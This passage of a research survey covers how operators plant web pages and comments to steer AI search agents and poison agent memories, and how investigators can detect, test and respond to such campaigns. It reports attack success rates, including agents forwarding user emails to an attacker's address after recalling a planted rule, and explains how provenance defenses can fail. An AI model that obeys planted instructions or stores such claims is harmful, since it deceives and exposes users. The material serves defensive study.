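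Averaged across the models, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases and a single source with fake credentials in 14%. Three sources that agreed succeeded in 25%, and three that also cited one another in 37%. With Gemini 3 Flash, success rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two that agreed and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference, so operators have a reason to make their sites look unrelated.

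In a smaller test about add-ons for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every fake add-on, so an audit that counts only successful attacks would rate it as perfect. But it gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without planted pages. GPT-5.4-mini answered those ten questions well but accepted the fake add-on in all ten cases with planted pages.

In an experiment with invented brands by Bi and colleagues, the two models tested under both conditions recommended fake brands less often when they could keep searching and choose which pages to open than when they had to answer from one batch of pages. Among agents with the cautious prompt that first accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence, 17 of 23 dropped the brand. However, there were only 23 such cases in well over a thousand runs in which agents saw a planted page.

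The experiment varied how well corroborated the planted pages looked but always used about five per brand, so it did not test whether more pages would have worked better.

### When there is no network to find

The experiments suggest that the amount of coordination a campaign needs depends on the question.

| Question | What the experiments support | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Names an obscure term or product | One page on an established site can be enough | One page |
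| Asks for advice on a topic where agents keep finding the same discussion | One comment can be enough, and three pages work somewhat better | One or a few comments |
| Asks for a recommendation that agents base on several sources | Several apparently independent sources work better than one | A small group of sites |
| Concerns a well-covered news subject | Even a very large network may have little effect | Possibly a large network |

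For the first two kinds of question, a coordination network may have nothing to link, but investigators can watch the likely targets instead. Gemini Deep Research cited 102 pages of user-generated content for at least two questions on the same topic. An investigator could compile a similar list and check those pages for new comments. After a draft of the paper by Zhang and colleagues appeared, a Reddit community about supplements recognized such attacks and changed its moderation.

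The evidence that recommendation questions require more pages is weaker. The steady increase in success rate from one source to three comes from a single model, the most vulnerable of the 13, and one source already succeeded 39% of the time. The Apollo-9 demonstration on Chinese television fits the pattern, because the insider published more articles before asking for a general recommendation, but it doesn't show that the extra articles were necessary.

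Even a campaign that needs three sites leaves little evidence for network analysis. Three sites form only three pairs, and one shared rare brand is weak evidence that a pair is linked. Detection is much easier when a vendor reuses its accounts for many clients, as in the Chinese GEO network. A company that sets up three sites for itself and never reuses them would probably escape this method.

### Testing whether the pages caused the answer

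An assistant may recommend Torvik because of the campaign or because Torvik has satisfied customers. Researchers can separate these causes by inventing a harmless product that only the planted pages describe. Guerra and colleagues put distinctive details into each page, such as a made-up professor and the name of a made-up study, so they could recognize planted content even without a link. They also checked what ChatGPT answered before the pages went online.

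An investigator could strengthen this design by inventing 40 products, choosing 20 at random and publishing pages only about those. Answers about the other 20 would show how often assistants invent details about unknown products. But the method can't measure the effect on a real company, because an invented product has no customers, reviews or competitors' articles for the planted pages to outweigh.

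For a real company, the investigator can save the pages that a search returns and build a test index, a closed collection that the agent searches instead of the web. The agent then answers the same questions with and without the suspect pages in the index. If it recommends Torvik in 48 of 100 runs with the pages and 30 of 100 without them, the estimated effect is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 31. If all the runs used one question, the estimate applies only to that question.

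Removing pages also gives the agent less to read, which could change its answer for reasons unrelated to the campaign. When Zhang and colleagues blocked user-generated content, one agent used fewer sources and made no extra searches to replace them. The investigator should therefore replace the removed pages with the next search results, and also run a version that removes the same number of ordinary pages. If Torvik's rate falls just as much in that version, the suspect pages had no more effect than ordinary ones.

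If the agent still recommends Torvik without the suspect pages, it may be relying on its training or on independent coverage. It may also be relying on copies of the campaign's articles on other sites, so the investigator has to remove those too. Outsiders can run this test only on agents whose searches they can intercept. For a closed product, the company that operates it would have to run it.

### Limits on planting content

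Researchers can plant a page in a test index without harming anyone, but this doesn't show whether a real search engine would have returned the page. Chen and colleagues assume it would, but Guerra and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Testing whether a real search engine returns the page means putting false content on the live web, where other people and their agents may find it.

Researchers disagree about whether planting test pages on the public web is acceptable. Zhang and colleagues refused because it would pollute public information. Guerra and colleagues went ahead with precautions. They avoided real people and harmful advice, discarded a seed about an invented medical regimen, did not promote the pages and took them offline afterwards. One page did mention the Epstein case, paired with a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails.

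Live tests are easiest to justify when researchers need to know whether search engines will return a page at all, and when the invented subject is something nobody would act on. A fake supplement belongs in a closed test, since a reader might try to buy it or take something similar. Posting fake comments in a real community is harder to justify than publishing a separate page, because members read the comments and moderators have to remove them. Taking a page offline doesn't delete any notes agents may have saved from it.

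## Looking for a campaign in agents' stored memories

An audit that asks questions in new conversations misses anything agents saved from a page weeks earlier. To find it, an investigator has to examine the agents' memories and measure three events separately: an agent writes a planted claim to memory, recalls it in a later session, and answers or acts differently because of it. In Yang and colleagues' notation, the write puts the claim in Mₜ, the memory after session t, and recall puts it in cₜ₊₁ = ρ(Mₜ, xₜ₊₁), the material the agent receives with the user's next request.

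The overall rate is the product of three rates:

P(effect) = P(written) × P(recalled | written) × P(acted on | recalled)

If each of the three steps succeeds half the time, the claim changes behavior in one case out of eight. Published rates are easy to confuse because "attack success rate" has no fixed meaning. Dash and colleagues use it for writes to memory, while *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) uses it for the final action.

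### How often agents write planted content to memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often assistants store planted content. They gave six models ordinary documents, such as news articles and legal filings, with added text meant to create a false memory about the user, for example that the user prefers a certain brand. In some tests the assistant wrote its own memories, and in others a separate program read the conversation and decided what to keep.

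The researchers compared two kinds of planted text. One was an instruction that a program had rewritten repeatedly until assistants obeyed it. The other was an invented user review containing the false statement. The table gives the write rates for 500 cases about preferences, beliefs and conversational behavior.

| Model | Optimized text, assistant writes | Fake review, assistant writes | Optimized text, separate program writes | Fake review, separate program writes |
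|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.2% | 75.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 3.0% | 80.4% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 79.0% | 86.4% | 5.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 62.8% | 78.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 62.4% | 54.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.2% |

The 99.8% on GPT-5.5 is therefore a result for a carefully optimized prompt injection. Paid articles are more like the fake reviews, although the articles make claims about a product and these reviews made claims about the user. The share of false statements stored also depended on the memory system. DeepSeek stored 79% of those in reviews when it managed its own memory, but the separate program stored only 5.4%.

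The researchers also took some texts that had worked in the main experiment and tried them by hand on live chat products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. Because the researchers only used texts that had already worked, these rates are weak evidence of how often an average attempt would succeed.

Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B, on 3,240 cases. OpenClaw stored the planted content 34% of the time and HERMES 67%, averaged over the types of attack. When the planted text repeated a claim so that it would survive into the session summary, the rates were 45% for OpenClaw and 85% for HERMES. The rates were 8% and 65% for plausible false statements without this repetition.

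Multiplying the rate at which claims were stored by the rate at which stored claims later affected behavior gives a success rate for repeated claims of about 5% on OpenClaw and 60% on HERMES, compared with about 0.5% and 25% for plain false statements. Repetition may not explain the whole difference, because the two attacks also reach memory by different routes. The researchers also put web content directly into the prompt, so the agents didn't have to find or open a page.

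### When a stored entry comes back

Recall depends mostly on what the user asks next. In the preference and belief cases, Pulipaka and colleagues found that a separate memory program recalled the false entry in 90% to 95% of later sessions on a related subject, but in only 3% to 8% of unrelated sessions. An investigator therefore has to ask the agent about packaging to find a false note about packaging.

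Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and planted an instruction in one tool result per run, usually in the first session, followed only by ordinary work. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna with unoptimized planted instructions on 93 sequences that each stayed within one kind of work.

| Memory system | Runs that stored planted content | Later tasks that recalled it | Later tasks it changed | Runs with at least one changed task |
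|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |

Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, yet their recall rates ranged from 33% to 90%. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the database held the full instruction, but a search returned only short facts that omitted it. An investigator who finds a planted claim in a database therefore can't assume that the agent ever receives it.

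Agents are also less likely to recall a planted instruction when their memories already hold many other conversations. With about 50 ordinary conversations loaded first, Letta's recall rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the instruction no longer changed any later task. Memora was less affected, and the instruction still changed at least one task in 45% of runs. Tests on agents with empty memories will probably overstate the danger to people who have used an agent for months.

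### When a recalled entry changes behavior

Leong tested 29 models and model versions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, measuring separately whether the agent stored a planted instruction and whether it later acted on it. In the first of four sessions, the agent looked up company rules and saved them. One planted document contained an instruction to send copies of outgoing emails to an outside address. After two ordinary sessions, the user asked for a draft of a status email in the fourth. Seven of the 29 sent an email to the outside address in at least nine of ten runs, 11 did so less often and 11 never did.

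A stored entry can look harmless until the user asks for the kind of task it affects. In this test, GPT-5.4 stored and recalled the rule in all 40 runs but sent no emails at all. The user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no content for it. When Leong supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the outside address in all 20 runs. The count also rose for GPT-5.6-sol, from none in 40 runs to five in 20, and for Claude Haiku 4.5, from none in 40 to six in 20.

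The wording of the entry also mattered. In the second test, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku stored a plain order to forward emails in 17 runs, and in 11 of those they sent an email to the outside address. In the other 23 runs, they stored a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or nothing about the address, and they sent no email to it. A detector that searches memories only for the attacker's address would wrongly count the warnings as poisoned entries.

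A faulty memory tool can also produce a false negative. In Leong's earlier results, a fault in the tool had discarded the planted rule as the agent saved it. GPT-5.1 sent the email in none of the ten runs with the fault and in all ten runs without it. Before trusting a negative result, investigators should check that the agent can save and recall a harmless fact.

In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, a recalled false memory changed 42% to 85% of related conversations, depending on the model, and 60% to 89% of tasks where the agent took actions. For GPT-5.5 in conversations, the rates of writing, recalling and using a false memory multiply to 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. With the fake review's write rate of 4.2%, the product is about 2%, assuming the agent recalls and uses both kinds of entry equally often.

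### Records that connect a memory to a page

To trace a stored claim to a campaign, an investigator needs records that the agent made when it wrote the entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording each entry's source type, time, supporting evidence and later updates, along with the operation that produced it. To detect a campaign, the investigator also needs the page's address and a copy of the page as the agent received it, since the operator may delete the page or show browsers a different version.

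A record about Torvik, the invented supplier whose boxes really hold 25 kg, might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Entry | Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg |
| Written | March 3, 10:42 |
| Source | Address of a review site and a copy of the page |
| Operation | The model summarized the page |
| Later changes | On March 20, the agent merged the entry with a note from a second site |
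| Recalled | April 7 and April 9 |

The row for later changes matters because planted content can spread within a memory. An agent may recall an instruction, follow it and save a record of doing so, creating another entry with the same content. During Yang and colleagues' unoptimized runs, in 18% to 40% of the tasks where the agent recalled planted content, at least some of it came from entries the agent had written or changed after the original session.

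It can be harder to record when an agent recalls a memory than when it writes one. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that works only if the agent recalls memories through a logged tool call. OpenClaw's memory searches would leave such a log. HERMES loads its memory automatically, so its records could show that the Torvik note was available but not whether the agent used it.

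### How merging and summarizing erase the source

An agent might store the note "A review site says Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg" and later shorten it to "Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg", which removes the reason to doubt the claim. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that a summary can score well on recall tests while dropping the sources a later audit needs.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the same claim came from the user in one conversation and from a source without the user's authority, such as a tool result, in the other. They then summarized the conversations using seven procedures for writing memories, each run with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memory entries gave a claim more authority than its source justified. On average, the systems dropped 74% of the claims from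 unauthorized sources, kept 8% with their status intact and kept 18% without it, so about two-thirds of the surviving claims had lost the information that limited their use.

The loss affected later actions. When models received such entries without a source, they took an action that required the user's authority in 50.3% of cases. Naming the source in the text of the entry lowered this only to 40.5%, but a separate label stating the entry's authority lowered it to 5.8%. In a complete test from conversation to action, automatic labels cut unauthorized actions from 16.9% to zero, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%.

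These labels distinguish users, assistants and tools. An investigator could learn from them that the 40 kg claim came from outside, but not which of six websites supplied it.

Ordinary software faults can erase source information too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a production system that rebuilt each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently discarded any source information not on the list. Because of a second fault, the system sometimes counted the same piece of support twice, which could make one page look like two. The developers fixed the first fault by making the software compare the total support before and after each merge.

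*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes a better merging rule. When a new fact adds detail to an existing entry, the merged entry keeps the source links of both. But the system skips a new fact if the existing entry already implies it, and the rule for keeping links covers only updates. So if an agent read the 40 kg claim on six sites in turn, its memory might record only the first site. An investigator would want the system to save the other five addresses even though the text of the entry doesn't change.

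### Blocking actions that depend on untrusted pages

Provenance can also limit what an agent does with a poisoned entry. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, built a system that records which earlier entries contributed to each new one. It also signs every entry and keeps a log in which later changes are visible. Each entry has a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for content from outside, and a new entry takes the riskiest level among the entries that strongly influenced it:

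trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

Here c is the new entry, p is an earlier entry it draws on, w is the estimated influence of p on c, and τ is a threshold. If a web page has an influence of 0.9 on a summary and the threshold is 0.3, the summary is as untrusted as the page. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the system checks the trust levels of the memories that led to the action and can refuse it or ask the user.

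In scripted tests of three kinds of memory poisoning, this defense stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped one. A signature proves which program wrote an entry, but an agent's own summary of a planted page has a valid signature too. The tests with live models were small. GPT-5.3-codex took the planted action in five of 20 trials without the defense and in none with it.

Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking eight recalled entries takes about 0.7, far less time than the model needs to answer. Estimating influence takes more computation, because the more selective method calls a second model for every write. The method that needs less computation treats everything the agent has just read as a full influence, so it labels too many entries as untrusted.

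Ouyang and Hou also show how the protection can fail. If the estimated influence falls by 30% with each rewrite, it drops from 0.9 to about 0.22 by the fifth version, which then counts as trusted at a threshold of 0.3. An entry with no recorded parent also counts as trusted. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on such entries, but it also blocked an email that the user had legitimately asked for in a saved reminder.

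Pulipaka and colleagues tried a simpler measure, marking outside content as untrusted and telling the assistant not to form memories from it. This cut the write rate for their optimized text from 99.8% to 1.8% on GPT-5.5, but only from 96.2% to 68.2% on DeepSeek.

MemLineage would do little against most commercial seeding, because recommending a supplier is not a sensitive action. The agent could still use the Torvik note to answer a question about boxes. But the system's records would help an investigator, since they show which notes derive from the same outside content.

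### Comparing memories across users

Some defenses look for entries that differ from the rest of an agent's memory. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can defeat these defenses by planting many similar entries until they become the norm. Six sites with the same claim could do this to a single user's memory. A company that runs agents for many people can also use as a baseline how often other users' agents have stored the claim in the past.

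A search of research preprints found no measurement of a real campaign in deployed agents' memories, and no published method for finding one by comparing different users' memories. Microsoft's data on real links is a count of attempts, and Pulipaka and colleagues tested live chat products with documents they had planted themselves. Detecting campaigns by comparing users' memories is therefore still a proposal, and its error rates are unknown.

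To look for a campaign in stored memories, the company would adapt the coordination network used for social accounts. It would reduce each stored entry to a claim and look up the page it came from. It would then link entries from different users if they make the same claim and trace to the same page or to pages that show other signs of a connection, giving rare claims more weight than common ones. The suspects would be the publishers of the pages. The linked users would be the people whose agents the campaign reached, whereas on a social platform the linked accounts are themselves the suspects.

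Suppose an average of two users a week store the claim that Torvik's boxes hold 40 kg. One week 40 users store it. Of their entries, 38 trace to six pages, and the other two match the usual rate. If users stored the claim independently at the usual rate, the weekly count would follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 40 or more would be about 2 in 10³⁷.

Chance is a poor explanation, but the week is less unusual than that figure suggests. Real counts come in bursts, because one newsletter can send many people's agents to the same page. If weekly counts still averaged two but had a variance of 20 instead of 2, a count of 40 or more would occur in about one week in 1,000 (using the negative binomial distribution, a common model for uneven counts). A company that tracked 100,000 such claims would then get about 100 false alarms a week.

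The company should also check how many agents were researching packaging. If 200 did so in a normal week and 4,000 did during a trade fair, the share that stored the claim was 1% both times. Agents often open the same few search results, so the company should also compare the six pages with the number behind notes about a similar supplier. Six is unusually few if 40 such notes usually trace to 25 pages, but not if they usually trace to seven.

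A product launch could produce the same numbers, but the pages would differ. Torvik might announce a stronger box, six trade magazines might report it, and 38 agents might save the news. The pages would then probably cite Torvik's announcement, and the new data sheet would list 40 kg. In a campaign, the data sheet might still list 25 kg while six recently registered sites each claimed to have tested the boxes themselves.

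Slow campaigns are harder to notice. If a campaign instead added 40 entries spread over 20 weeks, the weekly average would rise from two to four. Chance alone produces a count of four or more in about one week in seven, so a system that looks only for weekly spikes would miss the campaign. The total of 80 entries where the company expected 40 would be much stronger evidence, because the probability of a total at least that high arising by chance is about 1 in 60 million if the entries are independent.

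### The privacy problem

Memories can contain details about people's health, money and relationships, and users may not have agreed to let a company search them for signs of a campaign. Restricting the comparison to entries from public web pages would exclude much of this information, but a note from a page about a rare disease may still reveal that the user has it.

A company could have each user's software extract the claims and send only the claim and the page address, without the user's name. It could also hide any claim that fewer than 20 users stored in a week. That rule would protect people with unusual interests, but it would also hide the slow Torvik campaign, which reaches about four users a week.

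Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person contributed. With noise of about three users, a jump from two users to 40 would still be obvious, but a rise from two to four would disappear. Protecting individual users this way therefore also hides small campaigns.

A company can't compare memories across users if its product stores them only on each user's own machine. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes such a system. Local storage prevents remote attackers from writing to the store directly, but the agent can still save false content from a web page, and no central database would show that 39 other people's agents had saved it too.

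### Test agents with matched controls

An investigator can avoid reading real users' memories by creating test agents. For example, 200 agents running the same software could work for invented users. Half, chosen at random, would each read one of the six suspect pages about Torvik, and the rest would read control pages.

The closest control is a copy of the suspect page with only the load limit changed, from 40 kg to 25 kg. Any difference between the groups must then come from that claim or from chance. Using ordinary pages about Torvik as the control instead tests more broadly what agents would have learned without the campaign. Both comparisons can run in a closed copy of the web so that no other agent finds the altered pages.

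Each agent would then complete several unrelated tasks before the investigator asks it to order boxes from a simulated shop for a 35 kg load. The task has to involve an order, because Leong found that asking an agent for a draft may not show what it would do when asked to act. Some agents should start with dozens of earlier conversations in memory, since an empty memory makes recall easier.

The investigator would record all three events for every agent. Suppose 60 of the 100 agents that read a suspect page store the 40 kg claim, 45 recall it when they place the order, and 24 order from Torvik. If ten of the 100 control agents also order from Torvik, the estimated effect is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 24. The storage and recall counts show where the claim stopped having an effect. Here, 40 agents never stored it and another 15 stored it but didn't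 recall it.

Because the investigator assigns the pages, this experiment can't show how many real agents found them. The company could supply that number from its records of page visits, without opening anyone's memory. If 63 users' agents had opened one of the six pages, and 60% of test agents stored the claim after reading one, the company would expect about 38 stored entries, the same number as in the example. This estimate assumes that real agents save notes as often as the test agents do.

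## Judging a suspected campaign and responding to it

An investigator who has linked six sites that praise Torvik, the invented packaging supplier, may want to call them a campaign to poison agents' memories. That accusation combines five claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The sites acted together.** The evidence is similarity that chance and a shared subject can't explain, such as the same wrong load limit on all six.
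- **They hid their connection.** The investigator has to find out who controls or pays for the sites, and what the sites tell readers about it.
- **They aimed at agents.** Instructions to AI systems or a contract with a GEO vendor would support this. Articles that answer buyers' questions are weak evidence, because people also write them for ordinary search engines.
- **They reached agents.** Citations, page-fetch logs and memory entries can establish this.
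- **They caused harm.** This takes a comparison of what agents do with and without the pages, and evidence that somebody lost out because of the difference.

A failed campaign may meet only the first three conditions. An honest but mistaken review can meet the last two without any campaign.

### Why deception is harder to detect than coordination

Researchers have had good results in detecting coordination, but Cinelli and colleagues report "only limited results" in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful. An investigator can detect coordination by comparing visible actions with a null model. Inauthenticity is harder to establish because it depends on facts that posts rarely reveal, such as who owns an account and who pays its author. For example, a null model can estimate how often honest reviewers would name the same rare brand, but not how many of the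 reviewers who name it are lying about who they are.

Some researchers avoid the problem by treating exceptionally strong coordination as malicious. Investigators who follow that rule would wrongly flag a fan club that posts at an agreed hour and miss a vendor that spaces out its articles. Other researchers check whether a coordinated group also spreads propaganda, but this helps little when the group is praising a product such as cat food. Signs of automation don't show whether a campaign is malicious either, because the studies that Cinelli and colleagues cite found little or no correlation between automated and coordinated accounts.

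An investigator can sometimes test a specific statement. If a review site claims to take no money from suppliers, an invoice from the site to the supplier Torvik proves the claim false. If the site doesn't mention money, the investigator has to judge whether readers would have expected it to disclose any payments.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to a campaign. A detector finds 90% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1% of all others. It therefore flags 90 members and 999 innocent accounts, and only about 8% of its flags are right. In general,

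precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the campaign's share of all accounts, r is the recall and f is the false-positive rate.

The detector is still useful, because a flagged account is about 83 times as likely to belong to the campaign as a randomly chosen one. But somebody has to check the flagged accounts, which takes about 180 hours at ten minutes each.

Readers of published tests can miss this problem, because campaign accounts are often far more common in test data than on a real platform. In the 26 labeled datasets that Pote and colleagues used, the number of campaign accounts ranged from 0.08% to 93% of the number of ordinary accounts. On the Egypt/UAE dataset, which has 224 campaign accounts and 242 ordinary ones, about 99% of the flags from the detector in this example would be correct. On one of the Russian datasets, which has 20 campaign accounts and 25,550 ordinary ones,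 about 7% would be. The AUC doesn't depend on the ratio of campaign accounts to ordinary ones, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

Requiring a second signal to flag the same accounts can make the flags much more accurate. If the second signal has the same error rates as the first and the two make their mistakes independently, 81 members and about ten innocent accounts remain, so 89% of the flags are right. However, the investigator misses nine more members than with the first signal alone.

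The improvement shrinks quickly if the second signal tends to flag the same innocent accounts as the first.

| Innocent accounts flagged by the first signal that the second also flags | Wrong flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 10 | 89% |
| 10% | 100 | 45% |
| 50% | 500 | 14% |
| 100% | 999 | 7.5% |

Signals overlap like this when they have a common cause. Ten trade reporters who rewrite one press release may share a phrase, an error and a publication date, and the press release explains all three signals. Two unrelated agents with the same default schedule and language model may also match in timing and text.

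Investigators can measure how often two signals wrongly flag the same accounts by testing them on accounts that almost certainly have no part in a campaign. They would take the accounts that the first signal flags and count how many the second also flags. This requires a large sample, since a signal with a 1% false-positive rate flags only about 100 of 10,000 innocent accounts.

### Where the labels come from

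Error rates come from tests on accounts whose membership somebody has already established, and every way of establishing it biases the result.

Much of the research on social platforms relies on takedowns to identify campaign accounts. Pote and colleagues used Twitter's lists of suspended accounts, which the company no longer provides. The lists include only accounts Twitter noticed, so tests based on them favor detectors that resemble Twitter's own. If a campaign has 100 accounts and the platform removed 60, a detector might find 54 of the removed accounts and 36 of the others. It would have found 90 of the 100 accounts, but the test may count the 36 as false alarms. The campaigns in Twitter's lists also date from before ChatGPT, so their operators weren't writing for AI assistants.

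Purchased placements, such as those Tang et al. and Liu et al. ordered from Chinese vendors, give much more certain labels. But they reveal only vendors that sell to strangers, and only the accounts a vendor uses for a small order. Government operations and companies that run their own sites will never appear in such a sample. Purchases also supply no innocent accounts, so researchers can't use them to estimate the rate of false alarms.

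In planted tests, researchers know for certain which pages were planted because they wrote them. These tests work well for measuring whether agents pick up planted content, but poorly for testing detectors, because researchers choose harmless subjects, publish few pages and have no reason to hide from an investigator.

Human coders can label any account, including ordinary ones. But they often see the same titles and client names that the detector used, so they may repeat its mistakes. The choice of sample matters as much as the coder's skill. GEOHunter's validation sample, for example, had only seven accounts from outside the network. Purchases and coding work best together, with recall estimated from purchases and false alarms from a coded random sample of ordinary accounts.

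### People who openly organize to mislead AI

The Reddit group r/poison is a hard case because its members coordinate to mislead AI systems but don't hide it. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group gained 46,000 followers in the months after it was created in January. (A Reddit spokesperson calls it r/poisonai.) In June, posts falsely claimed that President Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him. For a time, when users asked, the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Trump had died of rabies on June 7.

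Reddit took no action because it considers the group clearly satirical. That is reasonable for human readers, since the posts mentioned superpowers and an article written in red crayon. But the quoted summary kept the death and its cause without the details that made the joke obvious. A platform may therefore be right to leave up a post that a search company is right to keep out of its answers.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a wider movement that mainly targets the training of future models. The rabies posts probably reached DuckDuckGo's answers through live search instead, because the story had appeared there, and somebody had apparently corrected it, within eleven weeks of the supposed death.

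Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the group's work is functionally similar to what brands do, and that whether it counts as poisoning or a brand campaign depends on perspective. The methods are similar, but investigators can distinguish poisoning from a brand campaign by what the people involved disclose.

| Case | Acted together? | Hid the connection? | Aimed at agents? |
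|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's six "independent" Torvik review sites | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the firm wrote them for agents |
| r/poison | Yes | No, though a single post may not mention the group's purpose | Yes |
| Fans who agree to praise a singer's album | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |
| Newspapers that run the same agency story | Only by using one source | No, if they credit the agency | No |
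| Articles that name the company that paid for them | Yes | No | Often |

Only the first row justifies an accusation of hidden control, though an agent shouldn't count the pages in any row as independent evidence.

Lawful marketing can look especially suspicious because a company may publish the same message many times. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, 陈 and 朱 (2026), two competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue that publishing true, verifiable information to be recommended is ordinary competition, and that frequent publication doesn't prove a violation. They would ask whether the content is true, whether readers can recognize it as promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or distorts competition. True statements can still fail that test. For example, ten articles might each describe a real strength of Torvik's boxes but together mislead consumers by never mentioning that the boxes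 collapse when wet.

### What a model provider's own records add

A company whose model helped write the content may have evidence of hidden control that outsiders lack. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation that both used ChatGPT.

The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did their research in good faith and wrote most of what it published, so a comparison of texts or posting times would have found real people doing original work. The evidence that the Russian operation controlled the center came from reports its operators had produced with ChatGPT, in which they discussed wages and whom to hire or fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Because an employer makes those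 decisions, OpenAI concluded that the operation probably ran the center and wasn't merely observing or working for it.

Other account data were less conclusive. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators mostly wrote their prompts in Russian and hid their location with VPNs. Many ordinary people in Russia presumably do the same, since OpenAI doesn't offer its models there. The operators also asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence operations, far more often than about any other Russian organization. OpenAI treated this as a sign of a connection but didn't attribute the campaign to a specific actor.

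The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The outlets had no common owner, and their other articles were presumably genuine. The bylines were the clearest public trace. Investigators with ChatGPT records could connect them because the same operators used ChatGPT accounts to polish articles and write pitches to editors.

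Operators have reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors, so a provider has to check their claims. OpenAI did so, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake accounts. It rated the Russian operation's impact 5 out of 6 and the Iranian operation's 4, partly because some false claims had prompted fact-checks and official denials. Those ratings describe effects on people. Placement in real outlets might work even better on agents, because the models Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to newspapers than to social media users, but someone would have to test whether assistants cite these articles.

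Account records can also widen an investigation. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that an inquiry into AI-written social media posts had led it to a website with copied academic work and an index that portrayed Russia favorably. But operators can avoid this scrutiny by running an openly available model on their own computers, and outsiders can't check most of what a provider reports. If researchers use banned accounts as labeled examples of campaigns, their data will overrepresent careless operators, such as those who write internal reports in ChatGPT.

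### Matching the response to the evidence

A response makes sense when its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. Let B be the harm that it prevents if the suspicion is right, and C the harm that it does if the suspicion is wrong. The investigator should act if the probability p that the suspicion is right satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, being 50% sure is enough. If removing an honest account does 20 times as much harm as removing a campaign account does good, the platform should be at least 95% sure before removing an account. The 89% from two independent signals would then justify giving an account less weight but not removing it.

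| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost of a mistake | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a cluster as one source | A common origin, whatever the intent | Independent reviews lose weight, though the cluster still counts once | Copy a competitor's honest reviews so that they look like one cluster |
| Lower the pages' rank | A common origin plus false claims or hidden control | Honest publishers lose readers and may never learn why | Order spam that praises a competitor, hoping its own site loses rank too |
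| Quarantine memories | A record that links them to suspect pages | The agent temporarily lacks true information | Repeat true facts about a competitor on suspect sites |
| Delete memories | Good evidence that the content is false or unauthorized | The user loses true information, and the investigator loses evidence | The same trick, with a lasting effect |
| Tell users | Findings that the company can defend in public | A false accusation damages a business | Get a warning attached to a competitor's name |
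| Remove accounts | Proof that each account broke a rule | Honest authors lose their work and audience | Make a competitor's real customers look like fake accounts |
| Involve regulators | Documents that show who paid and which claims are false | An innocent company faces an investigation | Commission a campaign that appears to come from a competitor |

Liu and colleagues got 13 promotional posts for $14, and a rival could frame Torvik just as cheaply by ordering similar posts about it. So a campaign that benefits Torvik doesn't prove that Torvik paid for it. Search companies can limit the damage by lowering the rank of the suspect pages but not of Torvik's own website or its independent reviews, so that posts bought by a rival do Torvik no harm.

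Some providers have already promised to filter planted content. DeepSeek announced on October 17, 2026 that its new search API would screen out GEO manipulation and low-quality AI-generated content. 寻空 (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that the announcement doesn't guarantee the filter can recognize all manipulation. DeepSeek would also have to measure how many honest pages the filter removes.

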